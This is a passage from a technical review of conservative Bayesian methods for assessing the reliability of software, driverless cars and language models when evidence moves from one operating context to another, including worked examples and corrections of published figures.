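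Unlike an ordinary prior, the worst-case prior depends on the record. After a death, it usually places the favourable probability θ at p_l instead of ε, because a car with a pfm of 10^-15 would almost never have had one. The lower limit p_l has no effect on the result while the record is clean, but it matters a good deal after the first failure. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, with one death, θ = 0.9 and p_l = 10^-15, a bound of 4.12 × 10^-9 takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.2 billion for an even prior. With p_l at 10^-12, it would take 2.2 billion.

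The bound is worst-case only over the choice of prior. It still relies on the Bernoulli model, in which miles are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends CBI to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. According to Salako and Muhammad, later work of this kind found that small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

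### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

To use a record from A, the assessor has to add a belief that connects the two contexts. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, gave one such belief a formal statement, apparently for the first time:

P(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ.

In their case, A is an old protection system in a nuclear plant, B is its replacement, and the operating conditions stay the same. Regulators already use the idea informally. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

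Littlewood and colleagues looked for the highest expected pfd that B could have. If A's pfd is known to be 0.001 and φ is 0.9, this is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1. There is a 10% chance that B is worse than A, with no limit on how much worse, so the worst case assumes that B then fails on every demand.

Failure-free tests of B soon remove such extreme cases. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that A's pfd is below 0.001, with φ still at 0.9. The highest expected pfd for B is 0.11 before testing and 0.00104 after 1,000 failure-free tests. More tests cannot reduce this bound below 0.001, because A's pfd might be that high and B might be no better than A. If the assessor also gives A a 50% chance of having no faults, 10,000 failure-free tests reduce the bound to 0.000037.

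They also warn that using A's record as a prior for B can be too optimistic, even when B is certainly no worse than A. Suppose the assessor's distribution for A is Beta(0.9, 900). Using it as the prior for B gives an expected pfd of 0.9 × 10^-5 after 100,000 failure-free tests of B. The true worst case is 2.6 × 10^-5, almost three times as high.

The reason is that B might be better than A only where A is bad. If both had a pfd of 0.01, B would fail early in the tests and the assessor would learn that it was bad. If B's pfd were 4 × 10^-5 instead, B would be better than A, but it would also be much more likely to pass all the tests while still being worse than the assessor expects. An assessor who pools the two records, or uses A's posterior without discounting it, therefore cannot defend the result as conservative just by showing that B is no worse than A.

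### The worst case in two contexts

Zhao and colleagues combine the no-worse belief with miles from both cities. The car has driven n_A miles in City A and n_B miles in City B without a death. The assessor believes with probability θ that the car meets the engineering goal in A, and with probability φ that the rate in B, X_B, is no higher than the rate in A, X_A. Neither rate can be below p_l. The prior now covers pairs of rates, and for a pair (x, y) the probability of no deaths in either city is (1−x)^(n_A) (1−y)^(n_B).

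In the worst case for a bound p on X_B, a car that misses its goal in A, which has probability 1−θ, misses the bound in both cities. It can do so without being worse in B, so all of this probability counts against the claim without using any of the assessor's doubt, 1−φ. A car that meets its goal in A can miss the bound in B only by being worse there, and the worst-case prior puts all of the doubt on this possibility. The remaining probability, θ − (1−φ), is that the car meets the goal in both cities.

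As in the one-city case, the record should be as likely as possible under rates that miss the bound and as unlikely as possible under rates that meet it, which gives three points.

| Case | X_A | X_B | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car meets the goal in both cities | ε | ε | φ + θ − 1 |
| Car misses the bound in both cities | just above p | just above p | 1 − θ |
| Car is excellent in A but misses the bound in B | p_l | just above p | 1 − φ |

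Multiplying each probability by the chance of the clean record gives the lowest confidence in B:

(φ+θ−1)(1−ε)^(n_A+n_B) / [(φ+θ−1)(1−ε)^(n_A+n_B) + (1−θ)(1−p)^(n_A+n_B) + (1−φ)(1−p_l)^(n_A)(1−p)^(n_B)].

If φ is at most 1−θ, the doubt is large enough to cover every case in which the car is good in A, so the confidence is zero.

Clean miles in A are evidence against a car that misses the bound in both cities, but not against one that is excellent in A and inadequate in B, because that car would almost certainly have a clean record in A. Only miles in B can provide evidence against such a car. Without miles in B, the confidence stays below 1 − (1−φ)/θ, however long the record from A. When θ is 0.9, this ceiling is 98.9% for φ = 0.99 and 77.8% for φ = 0.8, and the assessor needs a φ above 0.955 to reach 95% without driving in B.

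### From City A to City B

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the car has driven 69 million clean miles in City A, just enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers there. The operator wants the same confidence for City B. The last column below gives the miles the car would need in B if the assessor held the same beliefs but the car had never driven in A.

| φ | Confidence in B after 69 million miles in A | Further miles needed in B | Miles needed in B with none in A |
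|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0 | 69 million |
| 0.99 | 94% | 19 million | 79 million |
| 0.8 | 74% | 177 million | 194 million |

(Zhao and colleagues put the 177 million at around 170 million.)

If the assessor is certain that B is no worse, every mile in A counts as a mile in B. This is compatible with the warning from Littlewood and colleagues, because the prior for A here is a worst case instead of a full distribution. If the assessor has 1% doubt, the 69 million miles in A replace 60 million in B, and with 20% doubt they replace only 17 million.

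The result for φ = 0.8 seems paradoxical. The car needed 69 million miles to support the claim in A, where it started with no record. It needs more than twice as many in B, although it already has a record from A and is probably no worse in B. Zhao and colleagues imagine an assessor asking why not discard both the miles from A and the no-worse belief, and assess B from scratch. They reply that discarding knowledge may be unwise, but that comparing the two results can be informative. They also point out that the assessment of A rests on a 90% belief that the car meets its engineering goal. In B the assessor has only the weaker belief that the car is probably no worse than in A.

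The second part of the reply is that a 90% belief about A and an 80% belief that B is no worse guarantee only a 70% belief that the car meets the goal in B, which resolves the paradox. Starting from scratch with θ = 0.7 takes 194 million miles, so A's record does help slightly. An assessor who wants the 69 million figure for B has to justify a 90% belief about B directly.

Suppose the assessor can do that and keeps the other beliefs. Salako and colleagues derived the formulas for this case in their 2021 paper. With φ = 0.8 and 69 million miles in A, the car then needs 81 million miles in B, still more than 69 million. Two separate 90% beliefs allow a 10% chance that the car is good in B but certain to fail on every mile in A. None of the stated beliefs exclude this possibility, so Salako and colleagues include it in the worst case. The first clean mile in A rules it out, which lowers the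 assessor's confidence that the car is good in B.

With a firmer no-worse belief of φ = 0.95, the car needs 73 million miles in B if the assessor has a 90% belief about A alone, and 47 million if the assessor has that belief about each city. In this example, the old record reduces the driving below what a fresh start would require only when φ is higher than θ. When φ is lower than θ and the assessor holds the 90% belief about both cities, the exact value of φ does not affect the result.

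### When more success in A lowers confidence in B

A longer clean record in A improves the worst-case bound for B up to a point, and then makes it worse. The next table shows this for φ = 0.99 and no miles in B.

| Clean miles in A | Lowest confidence in B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 69 million | 94% |
| 633 million | 98.8% |
| 10 billion | 97% |
| 30 billion | 77% |
| 100 billion | 0.2% |

If the car has driven between about 93 million and 14 billion miles in A, it needs no driving in B to reach 95%. Above that range, the required mileage in B rises with the mileage in A, eventually by one mile for every 99 extra miles in A.

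The cause is the worst-case prior's third point. A car that only just meets its goal would have about one death in 10 billion miles, so driving that far without one suggests that the car is better than its goal in A. Under the worst-case prior, the only car that good in A is the one that misses the bound in B, so each further success in A makes that car more probable. Salako and colleagues describe the underlying belief as one that B is "just inadequate enough" whenever A is extremely good. They expect readers to object that experience would not support this belief, but an assessor who states only θ, φ and p_l has not ruled it out.

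For road deaths the problem is far off, since 14 billion miles is more than 50 times Waymo's total driverless mileage. It can arise much sooner for systems with less strict requirements. If protection software must have a pfd below 10^-3 and its engineering goal is 10^-4, the same beliefs give 95% confidence in B after roughly 1,150 failure-free demands in A, but confidence falls back below 95% after about 15,400. A busy industrial system could pass that number in ordinary use.

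Salako and colleagues give three possible explanations for why a carefully derived worst-case prior looks absurd. One is that the assessor may have left out a belief that the evidence supports. Most engineers would say that excellent performance in A makes good performance in B more likely, but φ is only an average over all the failure rates that A might have, so the whole 1% of doubt can fall on the cases where A is best. Adding a 90% belief about B does not prevent the decline. A stronger belief that φ is the same whatever the true rate in A would limit the decline, because success in A could then no longer reduce the probability that B is no worse.

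The prior may also be an extreme version of something plausible. A car might be exceptionally safe in City A because its engineers tuned it to that city's streets, and this could make it less safe elsewhere. An outstanding record in A would then be a reason for some doubt about the car's safety in B. Salako and colleagues say that an assessor cannot reject such a prior merely because its consequences are unwelcome. The remedy in this case is to gather evidence by driving the car in B.

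The third diagnosis is that the analysis contains a mistake, either in how the evidence was turned into constraints or in the model of how failures occur. For instance, if a fleet had driven 30 billion miles without a recorded death, the assessor might want to check whether the operator was recording every death.

The lower confidence figure is the correct worst case for the full record and the stated beliefs. Counting only the first 633 million miles in A, where the confidence peaks, would avoid the decline but leave out miles the assessor knows about. Salako and colleagues likewise warn against choosing between statements of belief based on which gives the better result.

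### Popov's comparison

All these calculations give each city one overall failure rate, and Popov objects to CBI for this reason, as he does to other single-rate models. He applied CBI to his example of 500 accident-free miles, using prior beliefs from his own model, and compared the results.

| Required bound on the pfm | Belief before driving | CBI, as Popov calculated it | CBI, corrected | Full prior, single rate | Popov's model |
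|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 41% | 54% | 41% | 56% | 36% |
| 0.003 | 82% | 93% | 82% | 91% | 76% |

Popov concludes that CBI is not conservative because it gives more confidence than his model does, but his CBI figures contain an error. The 93% cannot be a worst case, because the full prior for a single rate satisfies the same belief and gives only 91%. Popov took the 82% probability that the pfm is below 0.003 and placed it at 0.001, as if the assessor had been that confident of the stricter value. A correct calculation places the 82% at 0.003 and the rest just above it. A clean record is almost equally likely at both values, so the confidence stays at 82%. If the assessor states only a 2.8% probability that the pfm is below 0.001, the worst-case confidence is 5% for the bound of 0.002 and 7% for 0.003.

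The corrected figures of 41% and 82% are still higher than those from Popov's model, so part of his objection stands. With a single fixed rate, clean miles can never lower the worst-case confidence below the assessor's initial belief, but in his model they can. The theorem still holds, because it covers every prior for a fixed rate, while the rate in Popov's example changes with the mix of conditions. When the profile is fixed, clean miles raise confidence in his model too, and CBI is then more cautious than his model.

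Popov's other criticism concerns records with failures. He correctly calculates that, with two accidents in the 500 miles, his model gives 34% confidence in a pfm below 0.002, while CBI gives 0.003%. He set p_l at 10^-5, and a car that safe would almost never have two accidents in 500 miles, so nearly all the favourable probability disappears. With p_l at 10^-4, the confidence would rise almost a hundredfold, but only to 0.3%. A bound this sensitive to a limit that the assessor chose for other reasons has little practical use. The assessor would need to justify at least one more belief, such as a probability that the pfm lies between 0.001 and 0.002.

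Popov also says that results based on a single rate, including those from CBI, cannot be carried over to a different environment. The two-city theorem does carry them over, because it gives each city its own rate and allows the mix of conditions to differ. But the assessor has to express everything they know about that difference in the single number φ. The miles in A must come from the mix of conditions that the assessor had in mind when judging φ. If the operator drove most of its 69 million miles on quiet roads, X_A is the failure rate on quiet roads. An assessor who chose φ = 0.99 by comparing the two cities as a whole would then have compared City B with all of City A instead of with its quiet roads.

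## How strong the no-worse belief must be and what can support it

An assessor who gives B a 90% chance of being no worse than A may mean that if someone picked a context like A and a context like B at random, the second would be no worse than the first nine times out of ten. Or the assessor may mean that for this particular pair, whatever A's true failure rate is, there is a 90% chance that B's is no higher. Both beliefs set φ at 0.9, but success in A affects the two beliefs differently.

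Suppose that 20% of contexts like A have a failure rate of 10^-5 and 80% have a rate of 10^-3, while contexts like B are split evenly between 10^-5 and 10^-4. B is then certain to be no worse than A if A's rate is 10^-3, but has only a 50% chance of being no worse if A's rate is 10^-5.

| A's true rate | Probability of that rate | B no worse, comparing types | B no worse, whatever A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
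| 10^-5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10^-3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Both columns average 0.9. After 5,000 failure-free demands in A, the probability that A's rate is 10^-5 rises from 20% to 97%. For the assessor who compared types, the probability that B is no worse than A falls from 90% to 51%, because A is probably an unusually good context of its type and B may not be. For the other assessor, it stays at 90%. That assessor could at first guarantee only an 18% probability that B's rate is 10^-5 or lower, and can now guarantee 88%.

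Only the second belief is what Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call unconditional improvement. It requires that, for every range I of failure rates that A might have,

P(X_B ≤ X_A | X_A in I) = φ.

The two-city theorem requires φ only as an average, so a very long failure-free record in A can eventually lower confidence in B. Salako and colleagues had imposed the condition on three ranges of A's failure rate, but confidence in B still declined.

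### Which evidence supports which belief

Salako and colleagues list six kinds of evidence for a no-worse belief. They concern new systems as well as new conditions.

| Evidence that B is no worse | Belief it supports | Why some doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| B is new software built to A's specification by better methods | Comparison of types | B may be a poor product of a good process, or A a good product of a weaker one |
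| B is A with known defects removed | Unconditional | Fixes sometimes introduce new faults |
| B is A with an independent safety monitor added | Unconditional | Added protection occasionally does harm |
| A is a stress test with more of the demands that the hardware handles badly | Unconditional | Testers may misjudge the types or distort the demands |
| A is a stress test with more of the demands that are usually prone to software faults | Expected rates only | This program's fault may lie elsewhere |
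| B is an apparently easier environment for an off-the-shelf controller | Comparison of types | B may be harder for this particular controller |

The safety monitor is the clearest example of unconditional improvement. If it can only add a safe action, B fails only on demands where A would also have failed, so B's failure rate cannot be higher than A's. The assessor can conclude this without knowing either rate or which demands cause the failures. The only remaining doubt is whether the design or the analysis contains mistakes.

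When a car moves to a new city, the operator's argument determines which belief is justified. An operator who observes that suburbs are usually easier than city centres has compared types of area. An operator who shows that City B has fewer of the demands on which this car is known to fail, and that the car handles each type of demand equally well in both cities, can argue for unconditional improvement. Some changes support neither belief. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues mention a vehicle whose makers change it to improve its performance, which does not imply that it becomes safer.

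### The limit that φ sets

Under unconditional improvement, a clean record in A leaves the probability that B is no worse at φ. If the car has not yet driven in B, and the assessor's belief about the engineering goal concerns A alone, the worst-case confidence in B is simple to calculate:

confidence in B = φ × confidence in A.

With the beliefs of the road-death example, 69 million clean miles in A give 95% confidence in A. Under the stronger belief, with φ at 0.99, confidence in B is then 94%, about the same as under the weaker belief. After 30 billion clean miles in A, confidence in B is 99% under the stronger belief but only 77% under the weaker one. In this example, the stronger belief matters only once the record in A is long enough for confidence in B to start declining under the weaker belief.

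Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues proved what happens when the record in A grows without limit and B has had n_B failure-free demands. The assessor holds the same belief θ about the engineering goal in each context. The lowest confidence in B then tends to

φ(1−ε)^(n_B) / [φ(1−ε)^(n_B) + (1−φ)(1−p)^(n_B)].

As A handles more demands without failure, the posterior concentrates on the lowest failure rates for A that the prior allows. Unconditional improvement requires that B be no worse than A with probability φ even at those rates. In the worst case, A's rate is exactly ε, and B's rate is also ε with probability φ and just above p with probability 1−φ. With no demands observed in B (n_B = 0), the formula reduces to φ.

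The formula is the one for a single context, with φ in place of θ. At most, a perfect record in A replaces the assessor's initial belief about B with the strength of the argument linking the contexts. The advantage is greatest when operation in B begins and soon becomes small. Suppose the bound is 10^-3, the goal is 10^-4, θ is 0.8 and φ is 0.95. Confidence in B starts at 95% with unlimited success in A, compared with 80% without any record from A. It rises to 98% and 91% respectively after 1,000 failure-free demands in B, and to 99.6% and 98.4% after 3,000.

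If a regulator requires 95% confidence and φ is only 0.9, no record in A is long enough to make testing in B unnecessary. In the road-death example, the car would still have to drive 69 million clean miles in B, as many as a car with no record would need if its assessor started from θ = 0.9. If φ exceeds the required confidence, experience in A could in theory make testing in B unnecessary, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note. With 275 million clean miles in A, this would require a φ of at least 0.956.

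They expect φ to be higher than θ in many practical cases, because added protection rarely makes a system less safe, while a machine-learning system often fails more than its makers hoped. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) examined the condition at greater length in a doctoral thesis, *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, and found that it gives less pessimistic results than earlier forms of the no-worse belief in a broad set of practical situations.

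### Confidence that the software has no faults

An assessor can rely less on φ if they have good reason to think the software has no dangerous faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a probability of fault-freeness, unlike a failure rate, does not depend on the operational profile. Software without dangerous faults has a failure rate of zero in any context with the same range of demands and the same required responses. If the assessor is 90% confident that the software has no such faults, it has at least a 90% chance of surviving any number of demands in B. To get the same assurance for 10,000 demands from a failure rate, the assessor would have to show a pfd of about 10^-5.

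The range of demands has to stay the same for a fault-free claim to carry over. On Ariane 4, the alignment software could not receive a velocity large enough to shut it down. An assessor could reasonably have called it fault-free for that rocket, but the claim would have been false for Ariane 5.

Failure-free operation in context A cannot raise the worst-case probability that the software is fault-free, because a fault that almost never causes a failure would leave the same record. But it does raise the worst-case probability that the software will survive a limited number of further demands in A. For as many further demands as it has already survived, that probability is 83% if the initial probability of fault-freeness was 50%, and 97% if it was 90%.

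Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, extended this approach to changes in a system or its use. They found that evidence from before a change can add substantially to confidence after it, especially while there is little new experience. The contribution has limits, and its size depends on how strongly the analysis of the change supports the no-worse belief.

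In a simplified example, suppose the software has a 70% chance of being fault-free. If it has a fault, there is a 90% chance that it is no worse in B than in A, whatever its failure rate in A. If it is worse in B, the worst possibility is that it fails on its first demand there. Without a record from A, the software's chance of surviving a planned number of demands in B could be as low as 70%. A failure-free record of the same number of demands in A raises this minimum to 90%, and a record ten times as long raises it to 96.9%. No record from A, however long, can raise it above 97%, because there is a 3% chance (0.3 × 0.1) that the software has a fault and is worse in B.

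The assessor still has to justify the 70%. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence: earlier products of the same development process that proved fault-free, and verification methods known to catch a high percentage of faults. With both sources, nobody can be sure a past product was fault-free, only that it ran for a long time without trouble. They therefore treat such a product's pfd as either zero or very close to zero. They think developers can make inherently simple products fault-free, which limits how widely the method applies.

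### A car moving from winter to summer

In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the no-worse belief to a driverless car that stays in one city while the season changes. A is autumn and winter, and B is spring and summer. They count scenarios, such as encounters with other road users, instead of miles. Adverse scenarios, with rain, poor visibility or difficult traffic, make up 14% of scenarios in winter and 9% in summer. These figures are illustrative, not data from a real fleet.

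The required bound is a failure rate of 10^-3 per scenario, and the goal is 10^-4. The assessor believes with probability θ = 0.8 that the car meets the goal in each season, and with probability φ = 0.9 that summer is no worse than winter. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the study reports a worst-case confidence of 84.4% without any winter evidence and 89.9% after 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. It concludes that the increase levels off and that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

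The reported confidence figures are too high to be worst cases. The following prior satisfies all the stated beliefs:

| Case | Winter rate | Summer rate | Prior probability | Probability × chance of the clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the goal in both seasons | 10^-4 | 10^-4 | 0.7 | 0.621 |
| Always fails in winter, meets the goal in summer | 1 | 10^-4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Misses the bound in both seasons | just above 10^-3 | just above 10^-3 | 0.1 | 0.030 |
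| Never fails in winter, misses the bound in summer | 0 | just above 10^-3 | 0.1 | 0.082 |

The car meets the goal with probability 0.8 in each season, and summer is no worse than winter in every case except the last, which has probability 0.1. The last column is for 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios. The confidence that the car meets the bound in summer is 0.621 / 0.733, or 84.7%. The formula from Salako and colleagues gives the same result for these beliefs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit their proof and refer readers to Salako and colleagues for a similar one.

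The formula also shows what happens as the winter record grows while the summer record stays at 200 scenarios.

| Failure-free winter scenarios | Confidence in summer, reported | Confidence in summer, from the 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4% | 82.7% |
| 1,000 | 89.9% | 84.7% |
| 2,200 | not given | 85.8% |
| 10,000 | not given | 75.5% |
| 50,000 | not given | 5.3% |

Confidence peaks at about 2,200 winter scenarios and then falls towards zero. An average no-worse belief, the only kind stated in the study, allows this decline. Under the stronger belief of unconditional improvement, confidence would level off at 91.5%. But that belief does not support the reported 89.9% either, because a prior that satisfies it gives 87.3% after 1,000 winter scenarios.

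The study's general conclusion, that winter evidence can replace some summer evidence, still holds. By the 2021 formula, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 163 summer ones, somewhat more than the reported 120. The error matters more for the decision to deploy. On the reported figures, an assessor who needs 90% confidence would almost reach it with 200 summer scenarios, but the formula requires about 740.

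### From fewer adverse scenarios to a value for φ

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify φ = 0.9 by the fall in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9%, but they do not calculate one from the other. To see what the fall implies, let a be the car's failure rate in adverse scenarios and r its rate in all others. If both rates are the same in summer as in winter, then

X_A − X_B = (0.14a + 0.86r) − (0.09a + 0.91r) = 0.05(a − r).

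As long as adverse scenarios are the more dangerous ones, summer is certain to be no worse and φ is 1. The size of the fall in their share doesn't matter, since a drop from 14% to 13.9% would give the same result. There is therefore reason to doubt φ only if the shares might be wrong, adverse scenarios might not be more dangerous for this car, or the car's conditional failure rates might change with the season. Those rates could change if, for example, summer brings more cyclists or heavier downpours when it does rain.

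Suppose summer multiplies both a and r by an unknown factor k. The assessor has no reason to expect k to be above or below 1, and gives it a lognormal distribution with a median of 1. The table shows the resulting φ for different degrees of uncertainty about k.

| 95% range for k | φ if adverse scenarios are 10 times as dangerous | φ if they are twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 1.2 | 99% | 69% |
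| Within a factor of 1.4 | 90% | 60% |
| Within a factor of 2 | 73% | 55% |

The same shares of 14% and 9% are compatible with any of these values. A φ of 0.9 is reasonable if adverse scenarios are about ten times as dangerous and the assessor can show that the conditional failure rates change by no more than about 40%. If adverse scenarios are only twice as dangerous, a 6% rise in the failure rate in ordinary scenarios in summer would cancel the benefit, and that rise is far too small to detect in a few hundred scenarios.

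The calculation also shows that a comparison of profiles supports unconditional improvement if the assessor's uncertainty about k is the same whatever the true winter rate. But if engineers had tuned the car on winter roads, an exceptionally low winter rate might go with a high k. The assessor would then have only an average no-worse belief, and the worst-case confidence could decline again.

### Measuring how well data represent a context

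The shares of adverse scenarios are estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how closely a set of test scenarios matches the conditions a car will meet when data on those conditions are limited. The 2026 study mentions this measure as a possible future basis for φ.

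The method sorts scenarios into categories, such as "rainy, urban, night", and gives the unknown shares a Dirichlet prior, as Popov's model does. Here y_i is the expected share of category i, and n_0 is the number of scenarios to which the prior is equivalent. If the assessor then observes n scenarios in the new context, k_i of them in category i, the estimated share is

(n_0 y_i + k_i) / (n_0 + n).

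Assessors often can't justify a single value for n_0, so they give a range, and the estimate becomes an interval. Suppose the prior share of adverse weather is 30%, n_0 is between 5 and 20, and 9 of the first 100 summer scenarios are adverse. The estimated share is then between 10.0% and 12.5%. After 1,000 scenarios with 90 adverse ones, the interval narrows to between 9.1% and 9.4%. These intervals reflect only uncertainty about the strength of the prior and leave out sampling error, which alone would give a 95% range of roughly 5% to 16% after the first 100 scenarios.

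The final step compares the estimated shares with those in the test suite. The simpler of two measures is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no category in common. Like the shares, the distance is estimated as an interval.

The worked example has 1,600 generated scenarios in 32 categories. The researchers deliberately gave difficult conditions extra weight, so 38% of the scenarios have adverse weather, compared with 30% in the prior for real operation. They still report a distance of only 0.001 to 0.005 and call the suite highly representative, although its distance from the prior alone is about 0.11. They give no separate counts from real operation. The reported distance grows with n_0 exactly as it would if they had used the counts from the suite's own 1,600 scenarios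 as the observations, which would mean they compared the suite mostly with itself.

With independent data from B, the measure could show an assessor which categories A's record covers poorly. But it does not give a value for φ. The distance is the same whether B has more dangerous conditions than A or fewer, and it is too coarse for rare failures. If each category has the same failure rate in both contexts, two contexts at a distance D can differ in overall failure rate by as much as D times the gap between the highest and lowest category rates. Two contexts 0.0045 apart could therefore differ by as much as 0.0045 in failure rate, more than four times the bound in the winter example. To rule that out, the assessor needs an upper limit on the failure rate in the worst categories.

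### Track records of similar changes

History is the other main source for φ. Salako and colleagues would base the doubt about a software fix on how often fixes to systems of similar complexity, approved in a similar way, have made reliability worse. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023), in *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, likewise recommend studying history to learn how much to doubt each kind of safety claim. They note that some new airliners and nuclear reactors have proved less safe than their approval required.

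The assessor needs to know what fraction of changes made things worse, which is easy to confuse with the fraction of incidents caused by changes. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026), which studies regulated businesses such as banks, reports that changes cause a significant portion of IT incidents. If a bank made 10,000 changes in a year and had 100 incidents, 60 of them due to changes, then changes caused 60% of incidents but only 0.6% of changes caused one. The assessor needs the second figure, which requires records that link incidents to changes. *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes* attributes to inadequate data much of the difficulty businesses have in using AI to manage their IT services, and looks for better ways to trace incidents to changes.

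A change can also raise a failure rate without causing a noticeable incident. An assessor would need long records from before and after a past change to find out whether it made a very reliable system slightly worse. The no-worse belief is about whether a change does any harm, but history is better evidence of how often changes do serious harm.

The number of past cases also limits φ. If the assessor starts with a uniform prior for the fraction of changes that do no harm, then after 8 harmless changes out of 8, the next one has a 90% chance of being harmless. Reaching a 99% chance takes 98 out of 98. The assessor needs 29 harmless changes in a row to have 95% classical confidence that at least 90% of such changes are harmless.

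Driverless car operators have far fewer cases to draw on. Waymo's injury-crash rate is higher in three of its four other areas than in Phoenix, although the difference for Atlanta rests on few crashes. An assessor who treated these four areas as past moves from Phoenix, and used the same even prior, would put the chance that the next city is no worse than Phoenix at one in three. To defend a φ of 0.9, the operator would need specific evidence that the new city is easier for its cars than Phoenix.

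## Learned components and language models

An operator who argues that a new city is no harder for its cars has to show that they handle each type of demand equally well in both places. This is difficult when a neural network interprets the camera images, because the network learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote down. Engineers sort demands by conditions they can name, such as rain or darkness, but the network responds to patterns of pixels, and the patterns that make it fail may not match any of these conditions. For example, two cities can have the same share of rainy nights but different street lamps and road surfaces, which produce quite different images.

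Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates a demand from the many concrete inputs that can represent it. Let K(x | d) be the share of demands of type d that take the form of input x, and f(x) the probability that the system fails on x. The conditional failure rate of type d is then

q_d = Σ K(x | d) f(x).

A calculator that ignores spaces gives the same answer however the user spaces out a sum, so f is the same for every version and K doesn't matter. A network may classify two images differently, one correctly and one wrongly, even though a person could not tell them apart. Its failure rate for the type then depends on which versions are common, and can differ between A and B even though the network and the mix of types are the same.

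Failure rates can vary widely within a single named operating condition. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, list the operating conditions for a network that detects obstacles while a car parks itself. They divide each condition into bands, such as "medium speed" for 31 to 60 km/h, and fit a decision tree to simulated runs to find where operation stops being safe. In one branch of the tree, the boundary is at about 44 km/h, in the middle of the medium band. If that boundary is right, two sites with the same share of medium-speed demands could have very different failure rates because cars usually drive at 35 km/h at one and 50 km/h at the other.

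The boundaries may not transfer either. In the same branch, the published rules reject 50 km/h but accept speeds above 57 km/h unless the rain is very heavy. A car is unlikely to become safer by speeding up, so the tree has probably fitted chance patterns in the simulated runs.

### Separating a new mix from worse performance

An operator who moves a detector to a new place, camera or season can calculate how much of any drop in the detection rate a new mix of conditions could explain. Herd and colleagues tested a detector on driving images, and it found 65.0% of the people in clear daytime scenes and 58.1% on rainy nights. Suppose it moves to a city that has only these two conditions and finds 50% of the people there. Even if every image came from a rainy night, the change in mix would lower the rate only to 58.1%. At least 8 percentage points of the drop must therefore come from worse performance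 within the conditions, for example because a new camera handles glare differently.

The operator needs labelled images from the new city to find that loss. Unlabelled images show how often it rains at night but not how many people the detector missed. Labelling 400 people would measure a detection rate near 50% to within about 5 points, which is enough to find a large drop. But 400 labels are too few to reveal a change in the rate of a failure that happens once in 100,000 demands.

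Retraining changes the system itself. Reviewers can trace which functions use a corrected line of ordinary code, but retraining can adjust every weight in a network. Suppose it lowers the failure rate of the earlier example's car in dry daylight from 1 × 10^-5 to 0.5 × 10^-5, but raises the rate in rain from 12 × 10^-5 to 16 × 10^-5. In City A, where 5% of demands occur in rain, the pfd falls from 2.0 × 10^-5 to 1.8 × 10^-5. In City B, where 25% of demands occur in rain, it rises from 4.2 × 10^-5 to 4.9 × 10^-5. An operator who tested the update only in City A would conclude that it had made the car safer.

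### How HIP-LLM assesses a language model

Language models have no fixed operational profile, because each user decides what to ask. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) adapt software reliability methods to this case and call the result HIP-LLM. They define a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a stated number of future tasks without failure. The tasks are drawn at random from a given profile, and each starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones.

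In HIP-LLM, the assessor divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. The model attempts N tasks in a subdomain and gets C right. HIP-LLM treats C as binomial with an unknown success rate θ, so θ is one minus a conditional failure rate.

A hierarchical prior connects the subdomains within a domain, much as it connects plants in nuclear risk analysis. Each subdomain's success rate θ comes from Beta(μν, (1−μ)ν), where μ is the typical success rate in the domain and ν measures how closely the subdomains' rates cluster around μ. The estimate for a subdomain with few tests therefore also draws on results from other subdomains in the same domain. Domains are modelled as independent, so a good record in coding does not raise the estimate for legal work.

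The assessor doesn't know μ or ν, so μ has a Beta(a, b) prior and ν has a Gamma(c, d) prior. The assessor gives a range for each of a, b, c and d instead of a single value, which makes the prior a set of distributions, called an imprecise prior. For example, an assessor might expect a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues translate this into ranges of 8 to 18 for a, 2 to 4 for b, and 3 to 10 for c, with d = 0.1. These ranges also allow expected rates outside 0.8 to 0.9, such as 0.67 when a = 8 and b = 4.

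HIP-LLM applies the profile last. It multiplies each subdomain's success rate by the subdomain's share of the domain's tasks, adds up the results, and combines the domains in the same way. The shares can be fixed numbers, or distributions if the assessor is unsure how people will use the model. The program repeats the calculation for many combinations of a, b, c and d and reports the interval from the lowest result to the highest.

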